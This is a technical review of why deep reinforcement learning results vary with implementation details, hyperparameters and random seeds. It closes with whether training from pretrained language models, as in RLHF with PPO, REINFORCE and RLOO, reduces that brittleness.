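On HalfCheetah, the original TRPO code scored more than nine times as high as OpenAI's. On Hopper the two were indistinguishable, and rllab's version scored less than half as much as either. The implementations differ in details that papers often leave out, such as the optimizer that fits the value function, and these details matter more on some tasks than on others, so the gaps can't be blamed on one broken implementation. A new algorithm tested on HalfCheetah could look excellent or mediocre depending on which TRPO code it was compared with.

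Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, tested whether implementation details explained PPO's reputation for beating TRPO. The standard PPO code rescaled rewards, normalized observations, lowered the learning rate during training and set the initial weights in a particular way, but the PPO paper barely discussed these additions. Researchers usually ran TRPO without them. Engstrom and colleagues trained each algorithm with and without the additions, and concluded that they produced most of PPO's gain in reward over TRPO.

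They also removed PPO's clip while keeping the additions. Performance stayed about the same, whereas removing the clip in Schulman and colleagues' tests had made it far worse. The effect of the clip therefore depends on the code around it, possibly because the additions restrain the policy enough to make the clip unnecessary.

Comparing two or three versions can't show which of dozens of details matter. For *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) listed more than 50 choices from earlier papers and popular code, and built a single agent in which each could be switched independently. They first checked that the agent matched PPO's published results with every choice set as in OpenAI's code. They then trained over 250,000 agents on five robot tasks, varying related choices together at random.

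Normalizing observations helped on almost every task. The initial scale of the policy's last layer, which few papers mention, had a surprisingly large effect. Tanh did better than ReLU, whereas Henderson and colleagues had found that ReLU or a variant of it usually did best. Both studies may be right, since their other settings differed and the PPO results above show how much that can matter. But a recommendation such as "use tanh" is then hard to apply outside the setup that produced it.

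### Measuring the need for tuning

The number of settings has grown over the years. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts 3 hyperparameters in Q-learning in 1989, 16 in DQN and 25 in Rainbow, excluding those that describe the network. These counts don't show how much work tuning takes, since many settings might be safe to ignore, so the paper proposes two measures.

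Both start from a score that is comparable between tasks. Let $\hat p(\omega,e,h)$ be the average return during training of algorithm $\omega$ on task $e$ with settings $h$, and let $p_5(e)$ and $p_{95}(e)$ be the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results on that task. The normalized score is

$$\Gamma(\omega,e,h) = \frac{\hat p(\omega,e,h) - p_5(e)}{p_{95}(e) - p_5(e)}$$

*Hyperparameter sensitivity* is the gain from tuning separately for each task, compared with using the best single group of settings for all of them:

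$$\Phi(\omega) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\max_{h}\Gamma(\omega,e,h) \;-\; \max_{h}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(\omega,e,h)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of tasks. Suppose there are two tasks and three possible settings. One scores 0.9 on the first task and 0.3 on the second, another scores 0.2 and 0.8, and a compromise scores 0.7 and 0.6. Tuning for each task gives an average of 0.85. The best fixed choice is the compromise, at 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

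A sensitivity of zero means that the same settings are best in every environment. Those settings may still be hard to find, because all the settings near them could fail. An algorithm that does equally badly with all settings would also have a sensitivity of zero, so Adkins and colleagues plot sensitivity against the score after tuning instead of ranking algorithms by sensitivity alone.

Their other measure, *effective hyperparameter dimensionality*, is the number of settings that someone has to tune for each task to get at least 95% of the fully tuned score. Let $h^*$ be the best fixed choice, $h^e$ the settings used on task $e$, and $n(\omega)$ the number of hyperparameters. Then

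$$d(\omega) = n(\omega) - \max_{\{h^e\}} \sum_{i=1}^{n(\omega)} \mathbb{1}\left[h_i^e = h_i^* \text{ for every } e\right]$$

subject to

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_e \Gamma(\omega,e,h^e) \;\ge\; 0.95\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_e \max_h \Gamma(\omega,e,h)$$

The sum counts the settings that stay at their shared value on every task. If an algorithm has four hyperparameters and tuning just its two learning rates for each task recovers 95% of the full benefit, its effective dimensionality is 2.

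Adkins and colleagues applied the measures to PPO and six variants that normalize some quantity during training. They varied four hyperparameters: the learning rates of the policy and the critic, the strength of a bonus for random behaviour, and a parameter that controls how the critic's estimates enter the advantage. Five values of each gave 625 combinations. They trained each of the seven algorithms 200 times with every combination on each of five simulated robots, for a total of over 4.3 million runs.

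In this experiment, no variant of PPO both improved the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. All three ways of normalizing the advantage improved the score but made PPO more sensitive, although developers often expect normalization to make an algorithm easier to tune. Dividing advantages by their standard deviation, for example, cancels out the reward scale that caused trouble for DDPG. The score rose more than the sensitivity with the common method, which uses the mean and standard deviation of each small batch, but less than the sensitivity with the other two, which use percentiles. Normalizing observations may have lowered the sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell.

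The variants also differed in how many settings needed tuning. For some, the score levelled off after three of the four were tuned, while for others it kept rising with each additional setting. Two percentile-based variants had similar trade-offs between sensitivity and score, but one did better when only some of the settings were tuned.

These results have less seed noise than most in the field, because 200 runs reduce the standard error to about a fourteenth of the standard deviation. With five runs per combination, $\Phi$ would probably come out too high, since picking the best of 625 noisy averages separately on each task would favor combinations that scored well by chance. The learning rates differ by factors of ten, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of doubling one. Adkins and colleagues also discarded combinations that diverged in more than 10% of runs and left diverging runs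 out of the remaining averages, so a combination that failed in 8% of runs received no penalty for those failures.

All five robots come from one simulator and pose fairly similar problems, so Adkins and colleagues were surprised to find significant sensitivity. When they left out one robot at a time, the variants' positions relative to ordinary PPO mostly stayed the same.

### Whether good settings carry over

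An algorithm's settings may need retuning when the amount of training data changes. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the history of DER. Rainbow was the leading algorithm on the full Atari benchmark, where agents train on 200 million frames. When researchers introduced the much shorter Atari 100k benchmark, they reported that their new algorithm, SiMPLe, beat Rainbow on it. Another group then retuned Rainbow for the short benchmark, named the result DER, and beat SiMPLe. DER differs from Rainbow only in its settings, so the original comparison had partly measured how well Rainbow's old settings suited the smaller amount of data.

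Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested this systematically by varying 12 hyperparameters of DER and DrQ(ε) on 26 Atari games, with five seeds for each setting and about 108,000 runs in total. They trained on the usual 400,000 frames and also on 40 million. They could then compare how the settings ranked across amounts of data, games and algorithms.

Their score for a hyperparameter $H$ with $|H|$ possible values is

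$$\text{THC}(H) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\frac{\max \text{rank}(h) - \min \text{rank}(h)}{|H| - 1}$$

where the highest and lowest ranks are taken across the conditions being compared. If three learning rates rank 1, 2, 3 on a small amount of data and 3, 2, 1 on a large amount, their ranks change by 2, 0 and 2. Dividing by 2 and averaging gives 0.67. If the order stays the same, the score is 0 and the old choice is probably safe to keep. Values whose results overlap within one standard deviation receive averaged ranks, so that seed variance doesn't create differences out of nothing.

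The score measures changes in ranking. A high score means that a hyperparameter probably needs retuning, but it doesn't show whether failing to retune it would reduce the return by 2% or 80%. Adkins and colleagues' sensitivity metric does measure this loss, but only for whole groups of settings.

The ranking of algorithms can change in a similar way. Korkmaz argues from theory and large-scale experiments that the algorithm that performs best with little data does not necessarily perform best with a lot. Researchers may therefore need to reconsider both the algorithm and its settings when they train for longer.

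### How hard good settings are to find

An algorithm that needs tuning can still be easy to tune. If performance rises steadily towards a broad peak, a few trials will find good settings on each new task, so tuning only adds some extra runs. Tuning becomes unreliable if the good settings occupy a tiny region or if one trial's result poorly predicts the next run's.

The argument that hyperparameters are easy to tune comes largely from *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023). The paper varied up to 11 hyperparameters of PPO, DQN and SAC on tasks ranging from Pendulum to simulated humanoids, with five seeds per setting. Almost every hyperparameter mattered. The worst value lowered the median score by less than 20% in only 13 of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters usually dominated on each task, but they differed between tasks. For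 PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) and the clipping range mattered most on Pendulum.

Eimer and colleagues found that performance mostly fell gradually as a setting moved away from its best value, with almost no complicated interactions between settings. Henderson and colleagues, by contrast, blamed an "intricate interplay of hyperparameters" for the difficulty of reproducing results. They may disagree partly because Henderson and colleagues changed the size of the network in large jumps, while Eimer and colleagues left network architecture out of their search. The evidence against interactions also comes from Acrobot and Pendulum, which are among the easiest tasks in the study by Eimer and colleagues. ARLBench, a 2024 benchmark for tuning methods, provides broader data for settling the question, with 256 random combinations of settings and ten seeds each,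 across 21 environments. Because all the settings vary together, the data can show whether performance has one peak that a search can reach from any starting point or several where it could get stuck.

If the landscape is smooth, even a simple search should work. Eimer and colleagues tested random search and two other tuning methods, DEHB and PB2, giving each the computation of only ten full training runs. DEHB starts with many short runs and continues only the promising ones. PB2 trains several agents at once and can change their settings during training. The table gives the negative of the reward (lower is better), averaged over five repetitions of the whole search. For comparison, it also gives the best single run from an ordinary sweep of 125 runs.

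| Search | Random search | DEHB | PB2 | Best run of sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on Acrobot, 11 settings | 83 ± 5 | 71 ± 3 | 305 ± 186 | 81 |
| SAC on Pendulum, 3 settings | 401 ± 363 | 119 ± 12 | 106 ± 12 | 117 |
| SAC on Pendulum, 7 settings | 144 ± 48 | 112 ± 24 | 78 ± 19 | 117 |

The tuning method DEHB matched or beat the sweep with less than a tenth of the runs. On larger tasks, Eimer and colleagues report that good tuning software matched or outperformed a hand-designed grid with less than a twelfth of the compute. A full grid of three values for each of seven settings would take 2,187 runs. In a talk about the work, *Hyperparameters in RL and How to Tune Them*, Eimer concludes that tuning is "important in RL but also achievable".

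PB2 did badly on Acrobot, and random search on Pendulum varied so much between repetitions that a user who ran it once might have ended up with a useless agent. The paper's statement that all the methods found reasonable settings is therefore generous. The choice of tuning method adds variation beyond that from the seed, and a smooth landscape alone doesn't prevent it.

Seed variance can also mislead a search for better settings. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each gets one run. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of the ten scores will on average be $1.54\sigma$ above that setting's true mean. With the standard deviation of about 722 that PPO had on HalfCheetah, that is about 1,100 points, which the winning setting will on average lose on a new seed. Eimer and colleagues warn of this kind of overfitting. In one of their tests, the settings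 that random search had chosen fell from a good score to nearly zero on new seeds. They recommend choosing settings on one group of seeds and reporting results on another, which reveals the problem but doesn't by itself find better settings. Finding them takes several runs per candidate, and so more of the computation that tuning was supposed to save.

The best settings can also change during a single run, in which case a fixed value is a compromise between early and late training. Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023) found support for adjusting hyperparameters during training in *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*. PB2 can make such adjustments, but in Eimer and colleagues' larger searches it usually changed the settings at most once.

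### Learning from recorded data

Research on offline reinforcement learning hasn't shown that it is generally less sensitive to settings and code than online learning, even though a bad update can't spoil the recorded data.

*Beyond Success Rates* varied two hyperparameters of its four algorithms: the learning rate and a temperature that controls how strongly the policy favours recorded actions with a high estimated advantage. For each algorithm, it measured the share of settings that reached at least 90% of that algorithm's best success rate. On AntMaze-M, where a four-legged robot has to reach places in a maze, the share was 59% for QRL and 66% for CRL, but 3% for both GCIQL and GCIVL.

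The best success rates were much closer together: 84% for QRL, 83% for CRL, 74% for GCIVL and 70% for GCIQL. Comparing only tuned agents would therefore show a moderate difference in performance but miss a large difference in how hard the algorithms are to tune. Someone who tried ten random settings would almost certainly find one in the good region with QRL ($1 - 0.41^{10}$ is above 99.9%), but would have only about a 26% chance with GCIVL ($1 - 0.97^{10}$). Reaching a 95% chance with GCIVL would take 99 random settings.

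On two tasks where a robot arm handles objects, the order reversed. GCIQL and GCIVL reached higher success over broader ranges, with best rates of 73% to 91%, while QRL and CRL never exceeded 28%. An algorithm's robustness therefore depends on the task, even among methods that train the policy in the same way. The percentages also depend on the ranges searched, because adding many unreasonable learning rates would lower them all. *Beyond Success Rates* covers only four tasks and two hyperparameters, so it provides little evidence about the effect of varying other settings too.

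Even when the landscape is smooth, settings can be hard to choose in offline learning. Developers normally choose them by running the trained agent and recording its score. If they use offline learning because running a half-trained agent is dangerous or expensive, they can't do that, and have to estimate from the recorded data which agent is best. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that offline algorithms "are not robust to hyperparameter choices" and tested several ways to make such estimates. The estimates worked better for algorithms that keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data. With a good choice of algorithm and estimation method, selection was effective on several difficult tasks.

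Not all offline research keeps to this restriction. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025) points out that some methods are tuned extensively on the real task, while others are tuned using only related datasets. Published scores from the two groups are not comparable, because the first group benefited from test runs that a user in the field may be unable to make.

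## Why training from scratch varies so much

### The policy collects its own data

In reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised learning, a bad early update changes the later training examples, because the current policy chooses the actions that produce the next batch of data. Irpan suggests that this explains much of the difference between seeds. A policy that finds good examples early by chance improves and finds more of them, while one that doesn't comes to predict, with growing confidence, that nothing it tries will work.

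The effect is easiest to calculate when rewards are sparse. Suppose a random policy reaches the goal once in 1,000 episodes on average, and all other episodes give a reward of zero. The probability of seeing no reward in 1,000 episodes is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so about 37% of runs have had nothing to learn from by then. After 3,000 episodes, about 5% still have not received a reward. With the same algorithm and settings, the luckiest tenth of runs find the reward within about 105 episodes, while the unluckiest tenth need more than 2,300.

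If each success doubles the chance of another, the average wait is 1,000 episodes for the first success, 500 for the second, 250 for the third and so on, or about 2,000 in total. The first wait takes half of that time. It also accounts for about three-quarters of the variance between runs, because the variance of each wait is roughly the square of its average. If the task penalizes effort, as many simulated robot tasks do, a long wait is also harmful because the agent can learn to keep still before it finds the reward.

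Agents can also get stuck when rewards are frequent. Irpan describes a HalfCheetah that learned to move forwards on its back. He guesses that it first learned to fall forwards, then to flip over, and that pushing itself along upside down was by then easier to learn than getting up and running.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this growth of small differences a "cascading effect", and they observed it in their Breakout experiment. Agents that differed only in GPU rounding had identical experiences for tens of thousands of steps. In every group with a source of randomness, the scores were close together early in training and moved apart later.

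Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, found little sign that a lucky start decides the outcome. They studied a descendant of DDPG that controls simulated robots from camera images, on the five tasks where its results varied most. They trained pairs of runs that shared their initial weights and their first batch of random experience, but not the chance events afterwards. If some starts were lucky, the two runs in a pair would tend to succeed or fail together, but the correlation between them was close to zero. With ten pairs per task, the experiment could have missed a moderate correlation on one task, but the correlation was small on all five.

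This can be reconciled with the 44% spread that Nagarajan and colleagues measured when only the initial weights varied. Bjorck and colleagues let the other sources of chance vary too, and found that runs with the same initial weights no longer gave similar results. Both findings fit a process in which almost any small difference grows, and no set of initial weights is good or bad in itself.

Bjorck and colleagues also tested whether runs vary because an agent that can't yet interpret images behaves badly and so never sees the images it needs to learn from. They started runs with image-processing layers taken from an agent that had already learned the task. The standard deviation between runs, averaged over the five tasks, was 174 points with these layers and 181 without them, so poor image features were not the main cause of the variation.

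Small differences grow in supervised learning too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million weights, five times for each source of chance. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105, so either one alone produces most of the spread. The spread is still tiny, equivalent to a difference of less than 1% in the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token. This may be because every model trained on the same text, regardless of what it had learned so far. The small seed variance that *Beyond Success Rates* found in offline reinforcement learning is consistent with this explanation, but its algorithms and tasks differ from those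 in the online studies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixed data.

### Value functions that learn from their own estimates

Reinforcement learning researchers use the word *bootstrapping* for training a critic partly on its own estimates. The term has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap. In deep Q-learning, the network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and moves it towards the target

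$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\bar{Q}$ is an older copy of the network. An error in one estimate therefore becomes part of the target for another. The maximum makes matters worse, because it tends to select actions whose values the network has overestimated, just as the best of ten noisy scores is usually too high.

Bootstrapping can make the estimates grow without limit when two other conditions hold. One is function approximation, which means that different states share weights, as they do in any neural network. The other is *off-policy* data, which an older or different version of the policy produced. Suppose two states share a single weight $w$ and have estimated values $w$ and $2w$. The first state always leads to the second and neither gives a reward, so the correct value of both is zero. If the data contain only the step from the first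 state to the second, and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the first state is $0.99 \times 2w = 1.98w$. With learning rate $\alpha$, each update gives

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(1.98w - w) = (1 + 0.98\alpha)\,w$$

Raising $w$ is supposed to bring the estimate closer to the target, but it raises the target nearly twice as much as the estimate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight grows more than 11,000-fold in 100 updates.

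Removing any one of the three conditions stops this. If each state has its own number, raising the first estimate does not change the target. If the target is the observed return, which is zero, $w$ shrinks. If the data come from the current policy, they also include the step out of the second state. If that step ends the episode, its target is 0 and it changes $w$ by $2\alpha(0 - 2w) = -4\alpha w$, which outweighs the increase of $0.98\alpha w$.

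Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two deep Q-learning networks side by side on Atari games. The active network played the game. The passive network started from different random weights and trained on the same batches in the same order, but never chose an action during training. It generally did much worse, even though the data were enough for the active network to learn. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average over 57 games.

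In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew as training went on. To test whether bootstrapping was the cause, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on the active network's targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive network still failed in all but the easiest games. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it. A bigger factor was how rarely the data included actions that the active network rated poorly. When the active network took more random actions, the passive one came closer to matching it.

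An agent that collects its own data can correct some errors in its value function. If it overestimates an action, it will try that action, get less reward than it predicted and lower the estimate. But collecting its own data also compounds the effects of early luck.

### Noisy updates that move the policy too far

Each update estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled actions. In the earlier example with two actions and raw rewards, a single sample favoured the worse action half the time. Averaging 16 samples reduces that chance to about 10%, and averaging 64 reduces it to about 2%. On a robot task, the return after an action also depends on hundreds of later actions, so measuring the effect of any one action takes far more samples.

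How much damage a wrong update does depends on how far it moves the policy. Policies for simulated robots usually draw each action from a normal distribution. If two such distributions have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means are a distance $d$ apart, the KL divergence between them is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Moving the mean by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 when $\sigma = 1$, but 0.5 when $\sigma = 0.1$. A step that hardly matters early in training, when the policy is nearly random, can change the policy drastically later, when it is less random. By this formula, the 34-fold increase in KL divergence that Henderson and colleagues measured with PPO's larger network corresponds to moving the average action almost six times as far per update. A large mistaken step also degrades the next batch of data, which makes it harder to undo than a mistake in supervised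 learning.

Oversized updates could plausibly explain the spread between seeds, but the evidence for this is limited. Henderson and colleagues didn't test whether smaller updates would help the large network. Bjorck and colleagues tried two ways to limit updates on their image-based agent, and neither helped much. Capping the size of the gradient gave an average standard deviation of 188 or 197 points, depending on the cap, against 181 without one. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start gave 169, with a slightly lower average score. Their agent computes its policy gradient through the critic, so the result may not hold for PPO, which relies on sampled returns.

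### Networks that stop learning

An agent can have good data and still fail to learn from them. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC to make a simulated four-legged robot run. In one version, they let the agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those alone, then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

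No one would train an agent that way in practice, but replaying stored experience has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose the agent keeps all its experience and draws $B$ random items from it at every step. An item from step $t$ has a chance of about $B/t$ of being drawn at first, and the chance falls as the store grows. By step $T$, the agent has used the item about $B \ln(T/t)$ times. After a million steps, it has used an item from step 1,000 about ten times as often as one from step 500,000.

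Nikishin and colleagues ran SAC with nine updates per step, which made it perform poorly. To test whether the data or the network was the cause, they gave the agent's stored experience to a new network with random weights, which improved rapidly. The failing agent had collected adequate data but could no longer learn from it. They proposed periodically resetting some or all of the network while keeping the stored experience. Resets raised the interquartile mean from 0.38 to 0.48 for SPR on Atari 100k and from 501 to 656 for SAC on robot tasks, and often reduced the variation between runs.

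Nikishin and colleagues attributed the failure to overfitting to early data. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the experiment on another task and found a different explanation. The network's value estimates grew far too large even for the recorded actions, which a network that had only overfitted would value accurately. Correct values cannot exceed 100 when rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$.

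Hussing and colleagues traced the growth to actions missing from the data. The critic overestimated the value of these actions, the errors entered the targets, and the optimizer's momentum, which carries past gradients into later updates, amplified them. When they kept the policy close to the recorded actions, the values diverged much less. When they rescaled the output of the critic's next-to-last layer to length 1, the divergence disappeared and the agent began to learn as soon as normal training resumed. Agents without the fix could also recover, but slowly. Much of the primacy bias therefore seems to be a form of the bootstrapping problem.

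Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on a simulated ant for 50 million steps without changing the task. The average score over 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, the rest had become more alike, and the weights had grown steadily. PPO kept improving throughout when Dohare and colleagues added a mild penalty on large weights and a procedure called continual backpropagation, which gives new random weights to a few of the least-used units.

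This is training collapse, not seed variance, and it happens too late to explain many of the differences in shorter experiments. Henderson and colleagues, for example, stopped at 2 million steps, when PPO was still improving on the ant task. Still, the general explanation has gained support. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have shifted from explanations based on early overfitting towards causes they can measure inside the network, such as dead units and growing weights.

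### Failures inside the network's arithmetic

Bjorck and colleagues found that much of the variance came from a few runs that failed early and never recovered. On a task where a two-legged robot learns to walk, most runs ended with similar scores and a few learned nothing. They ruled out an oversensitive environment as the cause by replacing some of a trained agent's actions with random ones, which lowered its score only gradually.

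They identified the cause in the last step of the policy network, where the raw output $x$ passes through a tanh function that keeps each action between −1 and 1. The function's slope, $1 - \tanh^2(x)$, is 0.42 at $x = 1$ but only 0.00018 at $x = 5$, and the gradient that trains the policy is multiplied by this slope. If the raw outputs become large, the robot applies nearly full force at every joint and the policy almost stops changing. All the walking runs started in this state. Most left it, but in the failed runs the actions stayed near the limits throughout.

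Irpan saw similar behaviour in a simulated arm whose initial weights produced extreme forces, which made it spin instead of reaching for its target. He blamed too little exploration. The agent that Bjorck and colleagues studied adds random exploration after the tanh, so it kept exploring as usual, and the vanishing gradient is the better explanation there.

The modified version rescales the output of the next-to-last layer to length 1 in both the policy and the critic, penalizes large raw outputs, and adds an extra image-learning objective for the first 10,000 steps. The table compares 40 runs of each version.

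| Task | Original: mean | Original: standard deviation | Modified: mean | Modified: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 122 | 76 | 228 | 59 |
| Finger turn | 279 | 221 | 654 | 183 |
| Hopper hop | 176 | 90 | 231 | 41 |
| Reacher | 678 | 167 | 893 | 120 |
| Walker | 769 | 350 | 964 | 6 |
| Average | 405 | 181 | 594 | 82 |

The average standard deviation fell by more than half while scores rose, so the drop wasn't caused by more runs failing. The walker task accounts for about 70% of the reduction. On the other four tasks, the standard deviation fell by 27% on average, which suggests that saturated actions explain most of the variation on the walker but less of it on the others. With two further changes for sparse rewards, the average standard deviation over 21 tasks was less than a third of the original. Sixteen of those tasks were not used to design the first three changes.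 The modified agent did worse than the original on two of the 21.

The remedy works better for some algorithms than others. In 2026, Tanaka and Mahmood tested the same kind of rescaling, along with layer normalization, on PPO and SAC. Both methods narrowed the spread between PPO runs but left SAC's mostly unchanged. This supports the claim that part of the variance is avoidable, but most of SAC's variance remains unexplained.

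### What each cause depends on

| Cause | Depends on a random starting policy? | Depends on a learned value function? |
|---|---|---|
| Long wait for the first reward | Yes | No |
| Policy and data reinforcing each other | No | No |
| Diverging value estimates | No | Yes |
| Noisy or oversized updates | No | No, though a good critic reduces the noise |
| Failure after too many updates on early data | No | Largely |
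| Gradual loss of plasticity | No | No |
| Saturated actions | Unclear, but it appears early in training | No, but it needs a bounded output such as tanh |

Of these causes, only the wait for a first reward clearly requires a policy that starts at random, so it is the one pretraining can most directly remove. It can be a large source of variation. After Bjorck and colleagues made their agent more stable, four of the five tasks with the most remaining variation had sparse rewards.

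Value functions cause the most dramatic numerical failures, but they don't explain why some algorithms vary more than others. SAC bootstraps from off-policy data, which PPO largely avoids, yet Tanaka and Mahmood found a wider spread for PPO than for SAC. The comparison is rough, because they trained PPO for ten times as many steps and the two algorithms differ in many other ways.

Other causes of variation are harder to remove. Any agent that learns from its own sampled actions has noisy gradients and a policy that affects its future data, even if it starts with a good policy. Loss of plasticity isn't specific to reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues also found it in image classifiers that had to learn a long series of new tasks.

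## The argument that a pretrained model makes reinforcement learning stable

Some researchers expect the brittleness of classic reinforcement learning to fade when training starts from a pretrained language model. Their argument has four premises:

1. Much of the brittleness of classic reinforcement learning comes from weak starting policies and learned value functions.
2. A pretrained model already succeeds at some tasks some of the time, and puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step.
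3. The reward comes once per answer, so writing an answer resembles a single choice and training needs no value function.
4. Updates stay small and keep the policy near the starting model.

If all four premises hold, the seed and the settings should matter less. The argument is stronger for seeds than for settings, because the premises already assume sensible settings. For example, updates stay small only if the learning rate is low enough.

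### The case against PPO in RLHF

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) were the first to state this argument clearly, in *Back to Basics*. They reasoned that PPO's safeguards suit training in which a large update can wreck the policy, and that this danger is rare when the policy is a pretrained and fine-tuned language model. They tested this by using RLHF to train Pythia (6.9 billion weights) to summarize forum posts and answer chat requests, and Llama (7 billion) to answer chat requests.

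One experiment varied how much PPO relies on its critic. PPO usually computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \left(r_{t+k} + \gamma V(s_{t+k+1}) - V(s_{t+k})\right)$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only the first term remains, so the advantage depends heavily on the critic's estimate of the next state. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, all the critic's estimates cancel except $V(s_t)$, so the advantage is the observed return minus that baseline. Lower values of $\lambda$ reduce the variance but let the critic's errors bias the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at 1 and fell with each reduction in $\lambda$, so the added bias outweighed the benefit of lower variance.

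PPO's clip also had little effect. It acted on fewer than 5% of cases per batch on average, and removing it slightly improved the reward. These runs took only two gradient steps on each batch, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so the policy had little chance to move away from the version that generated the data. Runs that take many steps per batch may still need the clip.

Ahmadian and colleagues then compared PPO with simpler algorithms. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method from 1992, treats the whole answer as one action and here subtracts a moving average of past rewards. "Vanilla policy gradient" treats each token as an action and subtracts a learned baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) draws $k$ answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others:

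$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

The table shows how often GPT-4, standing in for human judges, preferred each model's answer to a reference answer.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Chat, Pythia | Chat, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

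The paper reports that vanilla policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3%, although the win rates in its table imply gaps of 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. The smallest gap could be due to chance, because with 1,000 test prompts the standard error of the difference between two independent win rates is about 2 points. The largest gap, on the Llama chat task, may reflect a failed PPO run, since PPO's answers averaged only about 16 tokens, compared with 39 for vanilla policy gradient and 61 for RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

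RLOO's lead of 6 to 9 points over REINFORCE suggests that gradient noise still matters, since RLOO reduces noise without adding bias. RLOO also generated more answers per prompt, so some of its lead may come from extra data. Either way, the results support dropping PPO's biased estimates more strongly than they support ignoring variance.

None of this directly tests whether seeds matter less. The table shows that methods with a reputation for high variance can perform well on average from a pretrained start, as the argument predicts, but it gives only one number per method and no measure of spread between runs.

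### Weak starting policies and learned critics

The premise about what makes classic reinforcement learning brittle is only partly true. Most of the known causes don't require a random starting policy, and learned value functions don't explain why PPO varied more between seeds than SAC. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that REINFORCE had failed on language tasks in studies that started from random or weak models. That fits the premise, but they didn't train from such models themselves.

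A critic can remain sensitive to the seed even when it starts from pretrained weights. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict how likely a fixed language model was to correctly complete a partial solution to a mathematics problem. They started from pretrained models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and used ten seeds for each size. The final error varied sharply between seeds at every size, and larger critics were hardly more accurate than smaller ones.

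Shan and colleagues blame the way a standard critic makes its prediction. It reads the partial answer and outputs a number in a single pass, which limits how many reasoning steps it can perform in sequence. They propose a *generative critic*, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its error fell as the model grew, and varied much less between seeds. The generative critic also keeps the pretrained output layer, which a standard critic replaces with an untrained one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reasoning and how much from keeping that layer.

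An unreliable critic does not necessarily make the final policy unreliable. Shan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model three times with VC-PPO, a version of PPO that pretrains a standard critic, and three times with GRPO, which has no critic. With both methods, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points between runs. Three runs per method are too few to rule out a moderate difference in spread, but there was no sign that removing the critic made training more repeatable.

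### Concentrated probabilities

Ahmadian and colleagues measured how Llama distributed its probability before reinforcement learning. After the first token of an answer, it put about 60% of the probability on a single token at each step, and more than 90% on the 16 most likely of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They took this as a reason to expect low-variance gradients.

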